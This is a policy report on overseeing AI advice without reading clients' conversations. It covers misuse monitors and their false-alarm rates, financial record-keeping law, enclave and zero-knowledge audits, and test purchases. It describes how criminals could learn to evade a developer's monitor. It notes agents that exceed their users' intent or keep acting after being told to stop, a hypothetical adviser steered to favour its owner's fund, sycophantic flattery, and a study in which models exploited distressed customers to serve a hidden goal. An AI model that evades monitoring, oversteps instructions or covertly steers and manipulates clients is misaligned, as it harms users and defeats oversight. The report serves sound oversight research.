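Serious misuse is rare, so alerts are hard to interpret even when the monitor is accurate. In a hypothetical example, customers hold 10 million sessions with a model, 100 of which involve serious misuse. The monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |
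| Total | 10,000,000 | About 10,090 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. For half to be genuine at the same catch rate, the monitor could flag only about one harmless session in 111,000, instead of one in 1,000.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could sort the alerts by reading them. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one person. A large company could afford that, and the reviewers would see all 90 real cases and learn what they look like.

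A developer that cannot read the text has worse options. If it suspended every flagged account, it would cut off about 111 customers with harmless sessions for each real case, assuming each session came from a different account. If it did nothing, the monitor would be useless. It could act only on alerts with a high severity label, which amounts to using a stricter monitor. Suppose 60 of the real cases and 100 of the false alarms received that label. The developer would then act 160 times and be wrong 100 times. It would also take no action on 40 of the 100 serious sessions, 10 because the monitor missed them and 30 because it gave them a lower label.

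Appeals could reduce mistakes, but clients would lose some confidentiality. A customer that has lost access to a model its business depends on has a strong reason to show the developer whatever will clear it, and may feel it has little choice even though the appeal is formally voluntary. If the developer suspended all the flagged accounts and one harmless customer in ten appealed this way, its staff would read about 1,000 private conversations with nothing wrong in them.

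Sending the alerts to customers, as EFS does, divides the work among them. If 1,000 firms of equal size held the 10 million sessions, each would receive about ten alerts, which would take less than two hours to read. A firm's staff can also check facts that no developer could, such as by asking the engineer whether she sent the requests.

The disadvantage is that the 90 genuine alerts could reach at most 90 of the 1,000 firms. If the 10 million sessions represented a month's use, an average firm would wait about 11 months for its first genuine alert and dismiss about 110 false ones in the meantime. By then its staff might dismiss the genuine alert out of habit.

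The monitor would also be harder to improve. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the stored information to train models or classifiers, so the company has to learn about false alarms mainly from what customers choose to tell it. A bank that explained why an alert was wrong might have to describe the confidential work that triggered it. Reporting only that the alert was false would protect the work but help Anthropic much less.

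### What the monitors look for

Anthropic says that EFS looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The beta can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. OpenAI similarly says that Private Safety Processing looks for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and for agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop.

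Neither company's list includes bad advice. Both lists are given as examples and may be incomplete, but almost everything on them is something clients do with the system. The exception is the wayward agent, where the system is at fault, but there the monitor looks for unauthorised actions. If the savings adviser could trade on a client's behalf and kept buying after the client told it to stop, a monitor of this kind might catch it. The monitor would not be designed to flag an adviser that merely recommended its owner's fund too often, or one that gave a hospital's doctors the wrong dose.

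Anthropic's studies of sycophancy and disempowerment do not fill the gap, because they covered only consumer accounts. Consumers are in nearly the opposite position to firms. Axios reported that OpenAI's new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic's 30-day rule did not change how it stores consumer chats. Someone who asks Claude about a divorce gets less confidentiality than a bank does, but Anthropic has at least studied how Claude answers such questions.

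Developers could add a check on advice to the same software. It would also suffer less from false alarms, because an overseer of advice often needs to know only how common a fault is, while a monitor for attackers has to be right about individual accounts. Suppose a grading program examines 10,000 answers, of which 500 are bad. It catches 90% of the bad answers, or 450, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500, or 475. More than half of its flags are wrong. But an overseer who knows both error rates, from a sample that people have checked by hand, can still recover the true rate *r* from the 9.25% of answers that the program flagged:

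0.9*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*) = 0.0925, so *r* = 5%.

The method does not require anyone to decide which of the 925 flagged answers were actually bad, and nobody loses an account. It fails if the error rates in the hand-checked sample do not hold for the other answers, which could easily happen if a grader that worked well on banking questions had to judge medical ones.

### Client-held logs as evidence about advice

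When a bank's own staff consult Claude, EFS creates a log that the bank holds. The monitors use this log to look for attackers, but an overseer would need the same kind of record to find systematic bias in Claude's advice. A firm with 1,000 conversations about choosing a fund could count the recommendations and detect steering as strong as the savings adviser's without showing any of the conversations to outsiders.

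Detecting a weaker tilt would require firms to cooperate. An increase from 20% to 21% takes about 10,000 conversations to detect, according to the earlier calculation. Ten firms with 1,000 conversations each would find nothing unusual on their own. If they added up their counts, they could detect the tilt, and each would have to disclose only how many relevant conversations it had and how many of those included a recommendation of the fund.

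EFS is currently poorly suited to this. If the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly, they cannot count anything in them either, and would need separate logs or a program that Anthropic allowed to read the protected form. Exame also reports that on Anthropic's own platform EFS covers only requests through the standard message interface and does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or hosted agent sessions. Thirty days is also a short time to keep records of advice. A client who took a bad recommendation in January might not discover the loss until the autumn. By then the record would be gone unless the firm had kept it longer by choice or under a record-keeping law.

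A client-held log also creates a legal risk. A firm that kept no copies under true zero data retention had nothing to hand over in a lawsuit. With EFS, the firm has a month of conversations in its own cloud account, and an opponent can ask a court to order it to preserve and produce the relevant ones. The firm at least knows about the demand and can claim privilege, whereas the ChatGPT users in the newspapers' case had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them.

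EFS's other costs seem modest for a large customer. Anthropic does not charge for it, and Turow expects the cloud provider's storage fees to be "immaterial". Someone still has to answer the alerts, which may be harder for a small firm without a security team.

### When the alert reaches the wrongdoer

Sending an alert to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know that a thief has one of its engineers' keys or that an agent has broken into its database. It usually also wants to know about a dishonest employee, but the alert may not help if that employee is on the security team that reads it.

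The arrangement is much weaker when the whole firm is dishonest. Suppose criminals set up a company, qualify for EFS and use Claude to plan attacks. The Safety Case would identify the conversations that gave them away, and they could learn by trial and error which steps to disguise. They would also control the storage and the keys. If they cut off the monitoring software, Anthropic would presumably notice that the scans had stopped and could end the service, but it would have no text to give the police.

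Anthropic has several defences against such a customer. It offers EFS only to eligible organisations, and it learns from its alert that something has happened even if the customer stays silent. Customers with temporary zero data retention remain subject to the Usage Policy, the real-time safety classifiers and the company's enforcement systems, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement for misuse. EFS customers probably have no more freedom than that.

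When Anthropic asks a customer to explain an alert, a dishonest firm will say that it was a false alarm. In the example of 10 million sessions, that would be true of about 111 alerts in every 112, so the lie would sound exactly like the honest answers. The number of alerts might help. If harmless firms of a certain size typically received about ten, give or take three, one that received 30 would stand out even to someone who had read none of the sessions. But a legitimate security company might also receive 30, and careful criminals could keep their use low.

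OpenAI's approach protects better against a lying customer, since the company can act on the label without waiting for a report. But it also leads to more mistakes against honest customers, who then have to disclose text to clear themselves. A neutral reviewer could reduce both problems. A firm with clearance to see a bank's confidential material and no stake in the outcome could read the flagged conversations and tell the developer only whether the alert was genuine. The bank would have to trust one more organisation with its text, which it had objected to in June, but this time it could help choose the organisation.

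When advice is faulty, the alert could reach the wrong party even if no one has committed a crime. The bank that owns the savings adviser is Anthropic's customer, so it would hold the log and the keys and receive any alert. Its clients, the savers, would have none of these. A check for biased recommendations would first alert the bank, which profits from the bias and could ignore the alert. A rule could require the bank to send the count of recommendations to its regulator too, without any saver's conversation leaving the bank's storage.

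## Record-keeping laws for advisers and for AI systems

Financial firms already have to keep records of much of what they tell their clients and show them to regulators on request. The American rule dates from 1948. Regulators never look at most of these records, but they can go back and read them if they suspect a firm of wrongdoing.

### What brokers and investment firms must keep

In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers brokers and dealers. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a firm to keep every communication it receives or sends that relates to its "business as such", including internal memos. The firm must keep these for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. It must keep records of the terms on which a client opened an account until six years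 after the account closes.

The firm must keep this archive in storage that either makes records impossible to alter or erase, or logs every change and deletion with the date and time. The SEC, the industry's self-regulatory bodies and state securities regulators can ask for any record, and the firm must provide it immediately in a form that people can read.

The European Union's counterpart is Article 16 of MiFID II, its directive on investment firms, published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, as *Article 16 Organisational requirements*. Firms must keep records of all their services, detailed enough for a national supervisor to check whether they met their obligations to clients. They must also record phone calls and electronic messages that relate to a client's order or are meant to lead to one, even if no order follows. They must keep these for five years, or up to seven if the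 supervisor asks, and give the client a copy on request.

The duty to record calls and messages may therefore not apply when a European client only asks which fund would suit them, with no order in view. The firm would still need some record showing that it had treated the client properly. The American rule covers any written message about the firm's business but does not generally require brokers to record phone calls. An American client who types questions to a broker's chatbot instead of phoning will usually leave a fuller record.

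European firms must tell clients in advance that they record calls about orders, and clients still call. This is some evidence against the claim that clients speak candidly only if they expect confidentiality. But money may be easier to discuss than illness, and callers may still withhold things.

### Fines for missing messages

In December 2021 the SEC began penalising firms that kept no copies of the business messages their staff exchanged on WhatsApp or by personal text. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, count about 100 actions and more than $2 billion in fines by January 2025. JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million at the start. In August 2024, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel, 26 firms agreed to pay a combined $392.75 million. The last group, twelve firms in January 2025, agreed to pay a combined total of over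 $63 million. BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025) notes that one of the twelve paid only $600,000 because it had reported itself, while the others generally paid between $4 million and $12 million.

The SEC fined these firms for failing to keep messages, regardless of what the messages contained. Some would have been advice to clients and others conversations between colleagues. SIFMA, the securities industry's main lobby group, complains in *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* that the cases involved technical violations, "not misconduct that harmed investors". According to Akin's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications*, the SEC believed the gaps had probably deprived it of relevant messages in other investigations. Because the firms did not keep the messages, it is hard to know how much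 bad advice they contained.

A pending case, SEC v. Arete Wealth Management, connects missing records to harmful advice. The SEC alleges that brokers recommended shares in an oil and gas offering, later exposed as a fraud, without disclosing what they earned from it. It says they texted clients to conceal the sales, although their firm prohibited business texts. Arete argued that the phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois disagreed and let the record-keeping claims proceed, finding that messages about soliciting customers and raising funds plainly concerned a broker's business. He dismissed one of the SEC's fraud theories, based on the use of texts to hide the conduct.

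If the SEC is right, the brokers kept off the record the advice that a regulator would most want to read. An AI adviser cannot switch to a personal phone, so an operator that logs all the AI's answers has a complete record of its advice. Staff can still avoid the log by asking an unapproved chatbot what to recommend and passing on the answer in person.

A ban on texting does little if nobody checks whether staff obey it. Early in 2026 FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, fined the firm Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 over missing texts. Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* reports that the firm had banned business texts but had no procedure for monitoring compliance. FINRA's investigation grew out of a 2022 award in a private arbitration, in which the firm had twice been sanctioned for failing to produce documents or texts, so an opponent had asked for the missing records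 before the regulator began investigating.

The American duties may soon become lighter. The SEC has brought no similar actions since January 2025, and its current chairman has criticised the earlier ones. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to propose clarifying or removing the "business as such" test. According to Corso's *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (2026), the SEC had told the White House by 30 November that it could soon propose lighter duties for investment advisers, who come under separate rules.

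Investment advisers generally have to keep messages for five years. SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) asks for three years for everyone, so that firms that are both brokers and advisers don't have to follow two schedules. Under that rule, a client who discovered in the fourth year that a retirement plan was unsuitable might find that the firm had lawfully deleted the conversation.

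### When the broker's adviser is a chatbot

American regulators already apply these rules to chatbots. In May 2024 guidance, FINRA told firms that a chatbot's messages to investors may count as communications that the firm must supervise. If the chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, the firm must also follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) repeats that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) adds that the duty to keep records covers chatbot outputs.

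It is less clear whether a broker must keep what its own employees type into an AI tool. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* argues that a prompt to a public chatbot is a communication rather than a private draft, because it goes to a company whose staff maintain and monitor the system. The article cites a recent ruling that AI use can defeat attorney-client privilege, and infers that this could happen only if people can see the prompts. That inference is too strong if the ruling is *Heppner*, where Judge Rakoff considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat privilege. The argument that people can see the prompts would also be weaker for a sealed service, so an employee who used one might have a better case for keeping no record.

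If the savings adviser described earlier belonged to a broker, the archive of its chats might not include the system prompt that made it favour the owner's fund. Rule 17a-4 counts certain sales scripts as communications, and an instruction to promote a fund is arguably a sales script, but the rule does not mention system prompts. In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms might monitor AI tools by storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when, but it does not present this as a separate legal duty.

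Chatbots also fit awkwardly into FINRA's message categories. A written message that reaches more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a qualified manager must usually approve it before use. One that reaches 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm can supervise more flexibly. A chatbot may send 1,000 clients differently worded answers in a month. Each answer goes to only one client, like correspondence, even though a single instruction to the chatbot can influence all of them.

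FINRA proposed in July 2026 to let firms decide which retail communications need approval in advance. Firms would have to weigh several risks, including whether a message promotes an affiliate's product and whether it appears tailored to an individual. A savings adviser that recommends a sister company's fund in a personal chat raises both risks, so it could face more scrutiny under the proposal.

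The same proposal would remove the current requirement that a retail communication recommending a security disclose whether the person who prepared it has a financial interest in that security. FINRA would instead rely on its general requirement that communications be fair, balanced and not misleading. Each of the savings adviser's answers might meet that general requirement on its own.

FINRA reads some firms' material itself. From 2023 to 2025, firms filed 1,315 communications containing their own rankings or comparisons of investment funds, and about 13% of them broke the rules, even though the firms knew the regulator would read them. Chatbot answers that nobody outside the firm is likely to read probably won't have a much better record.

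These duties apply only to certain kinds of firm. Someone who asks ChatGPT which fund to buy is not corresponding with a broker, so Rule 17a-4 does not require OpenAI to keep the answer. Many of the Americans who told Gallup that they had asked an AI tool for financial guidance were probably in this position. A developer whose chatbot recommended particular investments for a fee might need a licence, and the record-keeping duties would apply only if it did.

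### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires record-keeping for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses the system professionally. A bank that used another company's credit-scoring tool would be a deployer, while one that sold its own tool would be a provider.

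Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify when the system may pose a risk, follow its performance after sale and monitor its operation. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

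Article 12 does not expressly require the logs to contain the advice. It specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other systems, an operator could argue that the time of a session, the model version and any errors are enough. A regulator could reply that nobody can identify the risks of a system that gives advice without knowing what it advised. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of Article 12 better, but it does not necessarily require full transcripts. An entry such as "recommended product 4, model version 12" would let an overseer count recommendations without seeing personal details such as a client's divorce.

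Data-protection law favours short entries of this kind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and lets them keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. It gives extra protection to health information. The AI Act also makes its six-month minimum subject to data-protection law, so an operator could not use the Act to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely. The operator could keep short coded entries for longer and delete the text earlier, except where another law, such as MiFID II, requires the text.

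Most AI advice falls outside these logging duties. The high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, decide who receives public benefits, or help judges research and interpret the law. AI in regulated products, including some medical devices, can also be high-risk. A tenant who asks a general chatbot about an eviction notice isn't using a high-risk system, because the legal category concerns courts and similar bodies. Investment advice isn't on the list either, so the savings adviser would not be high-risk merely because it recommends funds. For ordinary chatbots, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with AI.

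The logging duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| | US brokers | EU investment firms | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they keep | Written communications about the firm's business | Records of all services, plus calls and messages about orders | Automatic logs of events |
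| Whether this includes the advice | Yes, if written | Enough to check compliance, and the exact words where they concern an order | Not expressly |
| Who keeps it | The broker | The investment firm | The provider and the deployer, for logs they control |
| Minimum period | Three years | Five years for calls and messages | Six months |
| Who can demand it | The SEC, self-regulatory bodies and state regulators | The national supervisor, and the client for calls and messages | The competent national authority |

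The words "under its control" could leave a gap for a sealed service. If a company sold consumers a sealed version of a high-risk system and stored the logs only on their devices, the consumers would control the logs instead of the provider. They would have no duty to keep them, because the Act does not treat a person who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes as a deployer. The system would still have to be able to record logs, but it is uncertain whether anyone would have to keep them. If a bank offered the same system to its customers, the bank would be the deployer and could hold the logs itself.

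### What auditors and researchers may inspect

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, without relying on logs, and can ask the developer for access to it. It can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. Its evaluators could test the model's answers without opening any client's chat, but they would miss a bank's instruction telling the model to favour the bank's own fund.

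The EU's Digital Services Act governs online platforms, and its Article 40 lets officially vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines. These are services that the Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as effects on public health or minors. A bank's savings adviser would fall far outside this scope, and a general chatbot would be covered only if the Commission treated it, or a search service containing it, as one of these large services.

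Even a large service can object to a researcher's request by saying that it does not have the data. That objection would be weak for chats a company had kept under ordinary logging, but the operator of Incognito Chat could truthfully say that it had no conversations to share. Either company could also object that disclosure would endanger security or confidential information. A national regulator decides whether to change the request after either objection.

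American audit bills have focused more on auditors and developers than on conversations. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors. That might make audits more trustworthy, but it would not determine which records an auditor could see. A 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certifier could in principle test a model's answers, but certification alone does not show what the model later tells a particular client.

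An audit of procedures can still uncover faults in advice. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, an auditor could have read the company's list of release tests and noticed that none tracked sycophancy. But an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had run its planned tests would have found nothing wrong.

### Could a sealed service give regulated investment advice?

If an American broker offered its clients a chatbot that worked like Incognito Chat, with disappearing messages and no copy at the firm, the broker would break Rule 17a-4 the first time the chatbot answered a question about a fund. The answer would be a written communication about the broker's business, which the rule requires it to keep. The broker could not shift responsibility to the company that supplied the technology, because the rule holds the broker responsible even when it hires someone else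 to keep the records.

The broker could still prevent the developer and the cloud company from reading the chats, because the rule doesn't require either of them to see the text. The model could run in an enclave that encrypts a copy of each exchange with the broker's keys and sends it to the broker's archive. Compliance staff could then open the records for a regulator. When the clients are the broker's own employees, the archive is a form of client-held log.

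An outside company that stores the archive usually has to promise the SEC complete copies on request, which it could not provide if it held only encrypted text. eCFR sets out an alternative for brokers with "independent access", meaning they can regularly reach their records without the storage company's help. The company then has to promise only to assist "within its ability" and not to obstruct an examination, which it could do without the keys. SIFMA reports that some cloud providers refuse to make any such promise, and wants the SEC to drop the requirement.

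On its own, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would not be enough for such a broker, because the stored text only has to be kept for 30 days and the customer's staff reportedly cannot read it directly. The broker would need a second archive that people can read, with records kept for three years.

The broker also could not leave the only key with the client, because it must provide records immediately, even if the client has lost the key, died or refused to cooperate. It also has to supervise the chatbot's messages, which is difficult if it can never read them. It could limit access inside the firm, for example by requiring two managers to approve before anyone opens a record, if it could still meet a regulator's deadline.

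European law leads to a similar result with a little more room for privacy. An investment firm may not outsource important work in a way that materially impairs the supervisor's ability to monitor it, so the firm cannot hand its advice to a system that neither it nor the supervisor can inspect. If a chat concerns an order, the firm must keep the messages. If the chat is only about what might suit the client, the firm could arguably keep a structured record of the recommendation, the reasons and the facts it relied on, and leave the rest of the conversation sealed. If a client mentioned an illness to explain a need for cash, the firm would then record "may need cash within a year" instead of the diagnosis.

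A licensed firm can therefore prevent its suppliers from reading the conversation, but it must keep its own access, and its regulator can demand the record. A client who wants more secrecy can ask Meta's Incognito Chat the same question. If the answer does not count as a regulated service, none of these financial rules requires anyone to keep it.

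## Audit methods that leave clients' conversations sealed

When no record-keeping law covers the advice a sealed service gives, an outside overseer has no archive to request. The overseer can still learn about the advice in four ways without opening conversations against clients' wishes.

| Method | What the overseer gets | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attested audit | A test result tied to one exact model | The developer's and the operator's |
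| Test purchases | Answers to its own questions | Nobody's |
| Signed transcripts | Real answers, with proof that they are genuine | The operator's to build the feature, then the client's |
| Noisy statistics | Approximate totals across all clients | The operator's |

The savings adviser described earlier, which recommends its owner's fund to 30% of clients instead of 20%, is a good test case for each method. So is a subtler version that steers only the 10% of clients who seem not to compare fees.

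### Attested audits

Someone who tests a model usually has to take the operator's word that clients get the same one. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions, because a developer that knew them could train the model to answer them well. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed putting both into an enclave:

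1. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation, so both parties can check what they are dealing with.
2. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test program and the questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. It signs a statement that ties the result to fingerprints of the weights, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
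4. When a client later uses the service, another enclave loads the model, computes its fingerprint and stops if it differs from the one in the log.

A developer therefore could not pass the audit with a careful model and then serve clients a cheaper or more flattering one.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% right, while the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor got 58.9%. Their rates of toxic output were 2.4% and 2.6%, respectively. The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with proof that the compressed model came from the full one. Given the 7.5-point gap on the knowledge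 test, such an audit is probably best treated as a rough guide to the full model.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. The enclave accounted for a factor of only 2.2. The rest came from running the model on ordinary processors, because Nitro Enclaves could not use graphics processors. At those rates, an audit of 3,000 conversations of 500 tokens each would cost $87 and take more than nine days on one machine, instead of about $2 and two hours. A regulator could easily accept that cost and delay, but at fewer than two tokens a second, the prototype would be too slow for live chat with clients.

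Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics processors with enclave support to cut the slowdown to as little as fivefold. Companies have since put such processors into commercial services, including WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, so speed is a weaker objection in 2026 than the prototype suggests. The need to trust the chipmaker is harder to remove. An auditor can repeat the test on several makers' hardware and rely on the result from whichever maker it trusts, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights and the questions.

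To catch the savings adviser, an auditor could ask it 1,000 typical questions inside the enclave and count the recommendations. The operator would have to load the system prompt along with the model, because the instruction to favour the owner's fund may be there, and clients' devices would have to check the fingerprints of both. The auditor could then measure the prompt's effect without reading it, which suits operators that keep their prompts secret. An attestation proves only that a particular test took place, and the test may be a poor one. For example, the subtler adviser would pass if the questions came only from clients who compare fees.

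### Proofs that do not rely on a chipmaker

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the weights, and it relies on mathematics instead of a chipmaker's signature. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer also writes the model's calculation as a very long list of equations, then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

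The checker verifies the calculation in milliseconds to seconds, without repeating it. Much of the calculation consists of enormous sums, and a method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round the checker sends a random challenge that a cheating developer is very unlikely to pass.

Making the proof takes much longer. AI hardware is fast because it uses low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often on numbers 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia and colleagues collected reported costs from different machines and settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable:

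| System | Model size | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | 124 million and 270 million | Up to 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for one 512-token audit question |
| A vendor's system, described in a blog post without peer review | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

A model makes a separate pass for each token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM, one pass at a time, would take about 18 days. Newer systems such as DeepProve prove a whole answer at once, but so far they have done this on models much smaller than the ones people consult. If outsiders confirmed the vendor's figure, live proofs would be practical.

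Slow proofs are less of a problem in audits. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that its committed model reaches a claimed score on questions the auditor chose, making it the zero-knowledge counterpart of an attested audit. Proving time rose only from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as model size increased from 0.125 billion to 13 billion parameters. At 130.6 seconds per question, 3,000 questions would take four and a half days on one graphics processor. But each proof covers a single pass over a text and leaves out some operations. A single pass could show which of five fund names the model rates most likely to come next, but not how it would argue for that fund over ten messages.

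Other researchers speed up the proof by accepting a weaker guarantee or using more machines. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports taking milliseconds to do what took zkLLM 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and reveals some of the weights because it opens the values along a path through the network. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once.

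None of these proofs would seal a conversation, because whoever makes the proof has to run the model on the client's question. The operator would see the question unless it made the proof inside an enclave. For a sealed service, zero-knowledge proofs could let the auditor rely less on the chipmaker, but the client would still have to rely on it.

### Test purchases

An overseer can skip the developer altogether and ask questions as a client would. The earlier formula for clean test results also gives the chance that *n* test purchases catch a fault at least once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 purchases, that chance falls quickly as the fault becomes rarer:

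| How often the fault occurs | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| One conversation in 1,000 | 95% |
| One in 10,000 | 26% |
| One in a million | 0.3% |

The overseer would need about 3 million purchases for a 95% chance of catching the one-in-a-million fault. This might not matter if the fault is a random slip, which would harm few people, but it matters a great deal if the adviser singles out one client in a million. Suppose it misleads clients who are over 70, have recently lost a spouse and have an inheritance to invest, and that each of these traits is independent and occurs in one client in 100. An auditor who posed as random clients would almost certainly miss the fault, while one who guessed the combination would find it on the first try. The *p* in the formula therefore depends on whom the auditor imitates as well as on the adviser.

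Test purchases are good at finding scattered errors. For *Can AI answer your money questions?*, the British consumer group Which? put 15 questions to five free chatbots and gave them overall scores of 60% to 68%. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* describes a larger test that put 121 questions to each model five times and rated only 43% of the answers fully accurate. Saturn, which commissioned the test, sells tools to human financial advisers. The standard was strict, requiring each answer to include every figure and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential.

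An auditor can look for uneven treatment by sending pairs of questions that differ in one detail. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) did this with savings advice from seven models in *Same Person, Different Advice*. They used 800 households from a US survey that asked the same person in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would accept. They gave each model every household's 2007 circumstances twice, once with the 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer, and asked what share of the household's savings should be in stocks.

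The recommended share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people's attitude to risk may have changed between the interviews, held before and after the 2008 financial crisis. But ratings collected six months apart, with no crisis in between, moved the advice by similar amounts. A client sees only one recommendation, so they cannot know how much it depended on one answer. A company that tests its adviser on a fixed set of imaginary clients would not notice either. A clarifying question may reduce this problem, since in the audit's scripted test it cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected the answer.

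Members of the public can also write the test questions. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues paid 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice for *AI Financial Advice* (2026), then added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that did not mention gender. The model advised men to put more into diversified stock funds than it advised women to. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label alone. These requests are probably closer to real ones than those an auditor makes up, though people may write differently for a survey than in private.

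Both audits queried the models directly instead of using the services that ordinary clients see. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) show in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* why that can mislead. They sent 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to ChatGPT and Gemini through both the public websites and the developer interfaces. When asked the same question moments apart, the website and developer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the source websites they displayed, and those of Gemini shared 15%. For more than a quarter of the questions, the assistants called some product the "best" in some repeats but not in others.

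These differences could soon have legal consequences. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so the Digital Services Act's rules on independent audits and researchers' access to data apply to it.

### Why targeted advice escapes the tester

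An AI adviser can exploit a client without the operator telling it whom to exploit. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended in everyday situations. They then gave each model a system prompt telling it to get the customer to choose the other option. In one case, an airline customer who mentioned being very short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the instruction, but when instructed, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

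Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. Jiang and colleagues measured this by pairing each message with a control in which, for example, the customer said that money was not an issue. Across the nine open-weight models, the instruction to promote the goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's finances as leverage, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for the controls. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Some models rarely promoted the goal; GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, did so in no more than 2.1% of replies at any level of instruction.

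Jiang and colleagues also found that the open-weight models were slightly less likely to exploit a customer's admission of ignorance than a claim to know the subject well. An auditor who assumed that a biased adviser would prey on the uninformed, and tested only for that, would have found no such pattern. Jiang and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves and studied single replies, so their results show what models will do when instructed to, but not how often real companies give such instructions.

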